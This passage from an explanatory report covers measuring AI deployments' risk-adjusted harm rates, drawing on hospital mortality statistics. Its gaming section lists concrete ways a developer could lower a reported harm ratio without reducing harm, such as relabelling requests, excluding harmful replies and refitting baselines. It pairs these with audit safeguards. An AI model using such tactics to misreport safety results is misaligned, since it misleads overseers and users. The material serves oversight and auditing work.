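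Shrinkage can hide harm in a small deployment. If the small deployment really is three times as harmful as the baseline, the company will report a ratio of only 1.18, and the deployment's users will get less protection because there are few of them. A deployment for people in crisis could easily be both small and dangerous.

The usual reply is to report both the shrunken estimate and the probability that the true ratio exceeds some unacceptable level. The model provides this probability directly.

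| | Small deployment | Large deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Observed and expected harm events | 3 and 1 | 300 and 200 |
| O/E ratio | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Shrunken ratio, weight 10 | 1.18 | 1.48 |
| Probability that the true ratio exceeds 1.25, weight 10 | 38% | Over 99% |
| Probability that it exceeds 2, weight 10 | 1.5% | Almost 0% |
| Shrunken ratio, weight 1 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Probability that it exceeds 2, weight 1 | 43% | Almost 0% |

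A 38% chance that a deployment is at least 25% more harmful than the baseline is large enough to take seriously, even though the estimate of 1.18 looks small. For severe harms, a company could investigate whenever this probability exceeds, say, 30%, instead of waiting for 95%.

This reply only partly works, because the probability depends heavily on the weight. The chance that the small deployment's true ratio exceeds 2 is 1.5% if deployments are mostly alike and 43% if they vary widely. A weight estimated from hundreds of ordinary business customers may be quite wrong for a mental health product. The company should therefore estimate the weight separately for unusual kinds of deployment, or show results for several weights. Someone should also read the three harmful conversations, which takes a few minutes and will probably teach the company more than it can learn from the model.

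### Why equal deployments can have unequal ratios

Different deployments' O/E ratios may not be comparable even with unlimited data and a perfect risk model, meaning one that gives every request's exact baseline probability of harm.

Suppose two deployments use the same new version of an assistant. In both, ordinary requests cause exactly as much harm as at baseline, and attacks cause twice as much. Attacks make up 10% of expected harm in one deployment and 90% in the other. Each O/E ratio is an average of the two multiples, weighted by shares of expected harm:

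$$0.9 \times 1.0 + 0.1 \times 2.0 = 1.1 \qquad\qquad 0.1 \times 1.0 + 0.9 \times 2.0 = 1.9$$

One deployment looks 73% more harmful than the other. Both ratios are correct, and the users of the heavily attacked deployment, along with the people its users target, do suffer 90% more harm than they would have at baseline. But a customer would gain nothing by choosing a deployment by its ratio, because both would handle any given request identically.

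A worse system can even look better in this comparison. A third deployment that causes 20% more harm than these two on every kind of request would have multiples of 1.2 and 2.4. If attacks make up 10% of its expected harm, its ratio is 1.32, well below 1.9.

This differs from the constant risk fallacy, in which the risk model miscalculates the expected harm from a deployment's requests. Here the expected harm is correct, but each deployment's mix determines how much weight each multiple gets. The ratios would be comparable if the deployments had the same mix, or if the new version had changed every kind of harm by the same proportion.

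In hospitals, the size of the problem varies. In *Differences in case-mix can influence the comparison of standardised mortality ratios*, Manktelow, Evans and Draper (2014) used the real mix of patients at 33 children's intensive care units in the UK and Ireland to calculate what each unit's standardised mortality ratio would be if all the units performed identically for every type of patient. They did this for four clinically plausible departures from the national death rates.

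| Scenario | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 1.04 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

A gap of up to 14% between identical units can change how units rank, but it would not make an average unit look disastrous. Evans and colleagues found larger gaps among 11 units for premature babies. They assigned both units in a pair the same death rates for babies at the same risk, then compared the ratios. The ratios differed by at most 8% among the three units that offered the full range of care. Between units of different kinds, one ratio could be 68% higher than the other. The largest gaps came from applying the death rates of a unit with only 11 deaths, so they may be exaggerated.

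The same study found that a measure of how similar two units' patients were could not reliably warn of the problem. Five comparisons gave ratios more than 20% apart even though the units' patient mixes overlapped by more than 90%. The bias also depends on how far performance differs from the baseline for each type of patient, which a comparison of the mixes doesn't measure. AI deployments probably differ more than hospital units do, since a coding tool and a companion chatbot may have hardly any requests in common.

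### Direct risk standardisation

The remedy is to give every deployment the same weights, as direct standardisation does. Few deployments have requests in every stratum, so a company would need the risk bands that Nicholl and colleagues used for hospitals, a method they call *direct risk standardisation*. An AI company would apply it as follows:

1. Use the risk model to give every request in every deployment a probability of harm.
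2. Pool the requests and divide them into about ten bands by probability, with roughly equal numbers of harm events in each.
3. Calculate each deployment's harm rate in each band.
4. Average those rates using the same weights for every deployment, namely each band's share of the pooled requests.

In the example, ordinary requests and attacks would fall into different bands. If each band accounted for half of the pooled expected harm, the two identical deployments would each cause 1.5 times as much harm as baseline performance on the pooled mix. The third deployment would cause 1.8 times as much, which correctly reflects that it is 20% worse than the other two.

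Bands with equal numbers of harm events spread the information more evenly than bands with equal numbers of requests, which would put nearly all the harm in the top one or two. But a deployment with 20 expected harm events would still have only about two per band, and one that receives hardly any attacks might have a top band that depends on a single event. Shrinkage or a longer period of data can help, but the method will not work for very small deployments.

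Bands also hide differences between requests that have the same predicted risk. Suppose attacks and messages from suicidal users both lead to harm 0.5% of the time at baseline, and the new version is worse only at resisting attacks. The two kinds of request share a band, so a deployment that receives mostly attacks will again look worse than one that receives mostly messages from suicidal users. The company should check the main kinds of request within each band before trusting the total.

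The method agreed closely with O/E ratios both for English hospitals and in a second dataset, from Nicholl and colleagues, covering nine emergency centres. In the second dataset, the two measures never differed by more than 0.03 and had similar standard errors. This suggests that ordinary O/E ratios are often good enough for general hospitals with broadly similar patients. A company can make the same check by calculating both measures for its larger deployments, and can keep the simpler one if they agree.

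### Published comparisons of AI systems

No AI company appears to have published O/E ratios for its different products, customers or regions. The closest comparisons, such as Sheahan and Carroll's ranking of 15 models on old public chats, test every model on the same requests. That ranking doesn't measure how much harm each company's own users experience, and it could change with a different set of conversations, for the same reason that the earlier figure of 1.1 can become 1.9.

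Sharma and colleagues compared topics within Claude's real traffic without adjusting for how vulnerable the users were, so their results show where disempowerment potential was concentrated but don't establish where Claude performed worst.

A company could combine the two approaches by replaying the same sample of requests through every deployment, with each deployment keeping its own system prompt and filters. However, some requests would make no sense in some products.

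### How often a high ratio finds preventable harm

Even when neither chance nor the mix of requests explains a deployment's high ratio, the company needs to know how likely it is that better safeguards would have prevented the extra harm. Hospitals have found that this likelihood can be low.

Girling and colleagues (2012), in *Case-mix adjusted hospital mortality is a poor proxy for preventable mortality*, modelled a regulator flagging the 2.5% of hospitals with the highest adjusted death ratios. If 6% of hospital deaths are preventable, which was the best estimate in the literature, at most 9% of the flagged hospitals would be among the worst 2.5% for preventable deaths. At least ten of every 11 flags would therefore be false alarms, and the regulator would miss at least the same share of the worst hospitals. If 15% of deaths were preventable, up to 30% of the flagged hospitals could be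 among the worst.

Preventable deaths are a small part of the total, so a hospital that doubles its preventable deaths raises its overall death rate by only 6%. In the model, typical differences in preventable deaths change hospitals' death rates by about 2.4%, while differences that risk adjustment fails to remove change them by about 9%, nearly four times as much.

*Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015) tested whether hospitals with higher mortality ratios have more avoidable deaths. Experienced doctors reviewed the records of 100 deaths at each of 34 English hospital trusts and judged 3.6% of the deaths probably avoidable. A ten-point rise in a trust's mortality ratio was associated with an increase of only 0.3 percentage points in the share of deaths judged avoidable (95% interval −0.2 to 0.7). The doctors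 found only three or four avoidable deaths per trust on average, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. They also agreed only moderately about which deaths were avoidable (a kappa of 0.45). But even an increase of 0.7 percentage points would make the ratio a weak guide to bad care.

AI systems have an advantage over hospitals because they could always have refused a request or answered it differently, whereas most hospital deaths would happen even with perfect care. In that sense, nearly all true harm events are preventable, although preventing some of them might mean refusing many legitimate requests.

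A false flag from the harm classifier is the closer equivalent of an unpreventable death. In the earlier example, doubling the true harm in the second language raised the number of flags by only 9%, much as doubling preventable deaths barely changes a hospital's total deaths.

Suppose true harm varies between deployments with a standard deviation of 40%, and everything else, such as errors in the risk model, moves their ratios by 10%.

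| Harm events counted (invented numbers) | Share that are truly harmful | Share of the variation in ratios due to true harm |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked flags, second language | 9% | 12% |
| Unchecked flags, English | 29% | 57% |
| Flags that people have confirmed | 100% | 94% |

Confirming flags before comparing deployments may therefore improve the comparison far more than refining the risk model. But the 10% figure for other errors is a guess, and the true figure could be much higher for deployments with unusual users. If it were 40%, true harm would explain only half of the variation even after people confirmed every flag.

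A company can measure the predictive value of its own ratios by copying the English study. It would randomly sample confirmed harm events from deployments with high, average and low ratios, and ask reviewers whether a reasonable safeguard would have prevented each one. It should multiply each deployment's preventable share by its harm rate before comparing deployments, since two deployments can have the same share but very different rates of preventable harm. The reviewers should not know which deployment a conversation came from. The doctors in the English study could have looked up each trust's mortality ratio, and Hogan and colleagues warn that this may have made the relationship look stronger than it was.

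## Gaming of adjusted harm rates

The errors described so far are honest ones, but once a harm rate affects a company's sales or how regulators treat it, the company has a reason to prefer a low rate to an accurate one. *Gaming* means lowering the reported rate without reducing harm. A company can do this by changing the data or whom it serves, and the people doing it may believe they are only correcting mistakes.

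### Six ways to lower the ratio

In the running example, 700 harm events occurred in a week when the risk model predicted 620, so the O/E ratio was 1.13. Each change below lowers the ratio to about 1 without improving how the assistant handles any request.

| Change (invented numbers) | Observed | Expected | O/E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 620 | 1.13 |
| Label 16,000 ordinary requests as adversarial | 700 | 700 | 1.00 |
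| Exclude 80 harmful replies as "security tests" | 620 | 620 | 1.00 |
| Turn away people in crisis, who send 50,000 requests | 600 | 610 | 0.98 |
| Start counting 5 million harmless automatic requests | 700 | 720 | 0.97 |
| Narrow the definition of harm, so that 12% of events no longer count | 616 | 620 | 0.99 |
| Refit the baseline to this week's data | 700 | 700 | 1.00 |

A company can lower its adjusted harm rate by recording requests as riskier than they are. The risk model gives an adversarial prompt 250 times the risk of an ordinary request, so the company needs to relabel only 0.16% of the week's traffic as adversarial.

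Excluding cases takes even fewer changes if the company picks them after seeing the replies, because each exclusion then removes one observed harm event and almost no expected harm. Leaving out every adversarial prompt would also give a ratio of 1.00 and would cut the crude rate from 7.00 to 3.72 per 100,000.

Turning away risky users lowers the ratio of observed to expected harm only if the company can identify risks that the risk model misses. In the table, people in crisis are assumed to send 50,000 of the 950,000 requests for personal advice and to have a harm rate of 200 per 100,000 requests, while the risk model assigns them the stratum's average of 20. Blocking them removes 100 observed events but only 10 expected ones. If they then turn to a less careful chatbot, total harm may rise.

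If the company starts counting easy automatic requests, such as those that generate a title for each conversation, the crude rate falls by a third, to 4.67. The O/E ratio also falls, but only because the risk model treats these requests as ordinary ones and so overstates their risk.

**Changing the definition or classifier** lowers the ratio only if the company keeps the old labels on the baseline replies. If it relabelled those replies too, and 12% of their harm events also stopped counting, the expected number of events would fall to 546 and the ratio would return to 1.13.

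Refitting the risk model after a bad period hides the deterioration. It also makes a later recovery look like an improvement, because the ratio will be 0.89 if the assistant only returns to its original performance.

A company can have a good reason for any of these changes. For example, the old labeller may have missed attacks, or the risk model may be out of date. The hospital evidence shows how hard it is to tell honest changes from gaming.

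### What New York's surgeons recorded

New York began publishing hospitals' risk-adjusted death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and individual surgeons' rates in 1992. In *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, Green and Wintfeld (1995) found that the share of patients whom hospitals reported as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4% between 1989 and 1991, and the share with congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% to 7.6%. They estimated that fuller recording of risk factors explained 41% of the fall in the state's risk-adjusted death rate.

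Patients rarely become that much sicker in two years, but the increase doesn't show that anyone lied. The reporting system was new in 1989, and surgeons had little reason to record lung disease carefully before it affected their results. The later records may well have been more accurate. The trend in adjusted deaths would still be misleading, because it compares years with different standards of recording. The New York State Department of Health's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative* describes rigorous data validation as part of the programme. Such checks can catch invented illnesses but can't easily recover records of illnesses that nobody wrote down in 1989.

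Steiner and colleagues defended leaving lung disease out of the risk score because surgeons can exaggerate it. Hospitals can also choose which records to improve. *Risk-Adjusted Mortality* describes how a hospital can find which recorded illnesses go with a higher predicted risk of death, and recommends teaching doctors to document those illnesses. Each new entry could be true, but the hospital improves only the records that help it. An auditor could use the same method to decide which labels to check first.

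### Which patients surgeons accepted

Published death rates can also change whom surgeons operate on. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002) used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to compare New York and Pennsylvania, which published bypass results, with other states. They followed all older patients admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, so that surgeons' choices about whom to operate on would not affect which patients were studied. They measured illness mainly by each patient's hospital spending in the previous year.

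After publication began, illness among bypass patients fell by 2.4% to 5.3% relative to other states, depending on the measure and the assumed starting date, but it did not fall among heart attack patients. The chance that a heart attack patient had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%. The whole increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before, and these healthier patients gained no significant benefit from the extra operations. Among the sicker patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points.

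Other evidence is more favourable. California Healthline's *Cardiac Care* describes a Duke University study in which deaths after bypass surgery fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationwide, with no sign that patients had less access to surgery. But deaths among people who have surgery will fall if surgeons turn away the sickest, even if nobody's care improves. *Cardiac surgery report cards* adds that hospitals' internal quality programmes, rather than the publication of results, may have caused the improvement. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* lists a study in which deaths fell no faster in Cleveland, which published results, than in the rest of Ohio.

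Dranove and colleagues' design is the better test of patient selection because it includes people who never had surgery. However, it covers only two states with report cards and their first few years, and it assumes that any other changes there also happened elsewhere. They also report that teaching hospitals began to treat more of the sickest heart attack patients, so publishing the report cards may have done some good. A review by Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, likewise finds modest improvements in some outcomes alongside avoidance of high-risk cases.

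Hospitals could also game a 30-day death rate by keeping dying patients alive until day 31. Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues (2019), in *Using a National Representative Sample*, looked for this in 1.7 million surgical admissions to 158 American hospitals and found no significant jump in deaths at any of them. Their test probably could not have detected one, because it appears to have compared five daily death rates before the cutoff with five after it. The lowest p-value that comparison can produce is about 0.004, and the significance threshold was 0.00029. The survival curve for all the hospitals combined is better evidence, and it has no sudden drop after day 30.

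### Palliative care in English hospitals

The largest changes in recording involved palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering rather than cure. In the Dr Foster mortality ratio, patients coded as receiving palliative care were treated as likely to have come into hospital to die, so using the code more often raised a hospital's expected deaths.

*Rigging the death rate*, in the London Review of Books, reports that after a consultancy told the Medway trust it had been underusing the code, the share of deaths there with the code rose from zero to 40% in three months. At Mid Staffordshire, the share rose from zero in late 2007 to 34% in the third quarter of 2008, and the trust's mortality ratio fell below 100 for the first time since 1997. The average for England in 2007–08 was 5%, according to Straight Statistics.

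Brian Jarman, who developed the ratio, told the public inquiry into Mid Staffordshire that the trust and two others in the region had made a "concerted effort" that removed deaths from their record, according to HSJ, a magazine for health service managers. The timing was suspicious, because use of the code increased during the regulator's investigation of Mid Staffordshire, a year after a rule change allowed the code to be used more widely. But the inquiry found no evidence of deliberate rigging and considered other explanations, including a new coding manager.

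The evidence is firmer on how Mid Staffordshire reacted to its high mortality ratio in 2007. According to the London Review of Books, managers told coders to avoid the codes that seemed most responsible for it, then checked the notes of patients who had died, looking for coding errors but not for poor treatment. *Patient coding and the ratings game* (Hawkes, 2010) pointed out that by 2009 the trust had an implausibly low ratio of 19.87 for deaths after a broken hip, against a national average of 100. The trust attributed the low ratio to better coding.

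Honest corrections to coding can change adjusted rates as much as gaming can. *Using hospital standardised mortality ratios to assess quality of care* (Scott, Brand and colleagues, 2011) describes a British hospital that had coded 22% of admissions as end-of-life care. A review of case notes put the true figure at 37%, and the correction lowered the hospital's standardised mortality ratio from 105 to 68.

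Recoding doesn't explain every improvement, either. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* found that most trusts changed some of their data after alerts about heart attacks or sepsis. But these changes raised the relative risk of death by 1% to 5%, so they can't explain the large falls that followed the alerts.

### What an AI developer controls

English hospitals controlled their diagnosis codes, but other organisations built the risk model and published the mortality ratio, and hospitals could not change what counted as a death. An AI developer usually controls the traffic labels, the risk model, the harm classifier and the decision to publish. It can also change millions of labels at once by editing the instructions of the model that assigns them.

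No AI developer appears to publish a risk-adjusted harm rate, and there appears to be no documented case of a developer gaming one. But developers make choices that affect their crude rates. OpenAI's ChatGPT figures, for example, left out business customers and conversations with attached files. OpenAI disclosed these exclusions, so they are not evidence of gaming, but they are a reason not to apply the figures to all of ChatGPT.

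Social media companies have published such figures for longer. In 2021 Facebook reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems had found about 97% before any user complained. That October, the Wall Street Journal reported an estimate from internal documents that automated systems removed posts responsible for only 3% to 5% of views of hate speech. Both figures could be true, because the first left out the hate speech Facebook never removed. Facebook replied that people should judge it by prevalence, the share of all views that contain hate speech, which it also published.

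Definitions of violations have also changed. Facebook's parent company, Meta, loosened its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025. Some posts that used to break the rules no longer do, so violation rates from before and after the change are not comparable. Meta announced the change and may not have made it to improve its statistics.

The closest documented case in AI involves publishing quality scores selectively. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. A company could report harm rates selectively in the same way. Suppose it calculates its O/E ratio with five risk models, each with an independent error of about 4%. If it publishes only the lowest result, it will understate the ratio by nearly 5% on average.

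### Safeguards

**Publishing crude and adjusted rates together** exposes the first kind of gaming in the table, because relabelling requests lowers the O/E ratio but leaves the crude rate at 7.00. *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios* shows that Mid Staffordshire's adjusted ratio fell from its peak in early 2006 while its crude death rate rose slightly. But excluding harm events or narrowing the definition of harm lowers both rates, so the company should also publish the number of requests, observed events, expected events and exclusions, with a reason for each type of exclusion.

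Freezing the risk model and giving a dated copy to an outside body prevents the company from quietly refitting it. The 16,000 relabelled requests would still raise expected harm, so the company must also keep a fixed version of the labeller. Whenever it updates the model or the labeller, it must publish a comparison of the old and new versions.

**Using only risk factors that the developer cannot set** prevents the developer from inflating them. England's current official hospital death indicator does not adjust for palliative care because trusts record it so differently. NHS Digital's *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* (2026) gives the share of patients and deaths coded as palliative care alongside the results. Trusts therefore cannot improve their results by coding more patients as palliative, but a trust that actually cares for many dying patients will look worse.

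An AI company would face a similar drawback. A public tool could identify the language of a message, but deciding whether a prompt is an attack takes judgement. If the invented company dropped the adversarial label, keeping personal advice separate and combining the other two strata, its expected harm would fall from 620 to about 466. The O/E ratio would rise from 1.13 to 1.50, and even an unchanged system would have a ratio of 1.33.

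**Having outsiders relabel samples** works well if they sample the right requests. After the relabelling in the table, 24% of the requests marked as adversarial would be ordinary, so auditors who read 100 of them would find about 24 mistakes. A random sample of 1,000 requests from all traffic would contain only one or two of these mistakes. Honest labellers also make mistakes, so the auditors need to compare their results with a similar sample from the baseline period. They need to draw both samples from the complete log, since a file prepared by the company may leave out the excluded cases. Privacy rules may limit their access to the log.

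**Testing for sudden shifts in recorded risk** would have flagged Medway and Mid Staffordshire. In a comment on the Straight Statistics article, Jarman accepted that hospitals could game their coding but said analysts could detect step changes and measure their effect. In the invented example, relabelling raises the average predicted risk from 6.20 to 7.00 per 100,000. But a genuine change in traffic had already raised it from 3.86 to 6.20, so a jump alone doesn't show that the labelling has changed. To check, an auditor can run the current labeller on stored baseline requests. If it labels far more of them as attacks than the original labeller did, the labelling has changed. A weekly test can miss slow relabelling, so the auditor should compare the current labeller with the original one and not just with last month's.

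These checks would mostly miss a company that turns away risky users. Dranove and colleagues could follow heart attack patients who never had surgery, but nobody can follow a blocked user to another company's chatbot. If companies published how many accounts they block and how many requests they refuse, outsiders would at least know when to ask questions.

### What developers have to report

The main AI laws require developers to report serious incidents, but not harm rates. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Most of the harms this kind of monitoring counts, such as bad replies about self-harm, are far less severe than that. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic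 risk to track and report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice from 2025 explains how they can comply.

Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users were in crisis, because the chatbot got better at recognising them, or because the product grew. Without the number of users or conversations, the count can't show whether the chatbot became safer.

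The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to what an auditor would need. It requires the largest online platforms to publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy for each official EU language, and to pay for yearly independent audits. But its moderation rules were designed for content that users post, not for a chatbot's replies. None of these laws requires an AI developer to publish even a crude harm rate, or to commit to its definition of harm, traffic labels and baseline before seeing the results.
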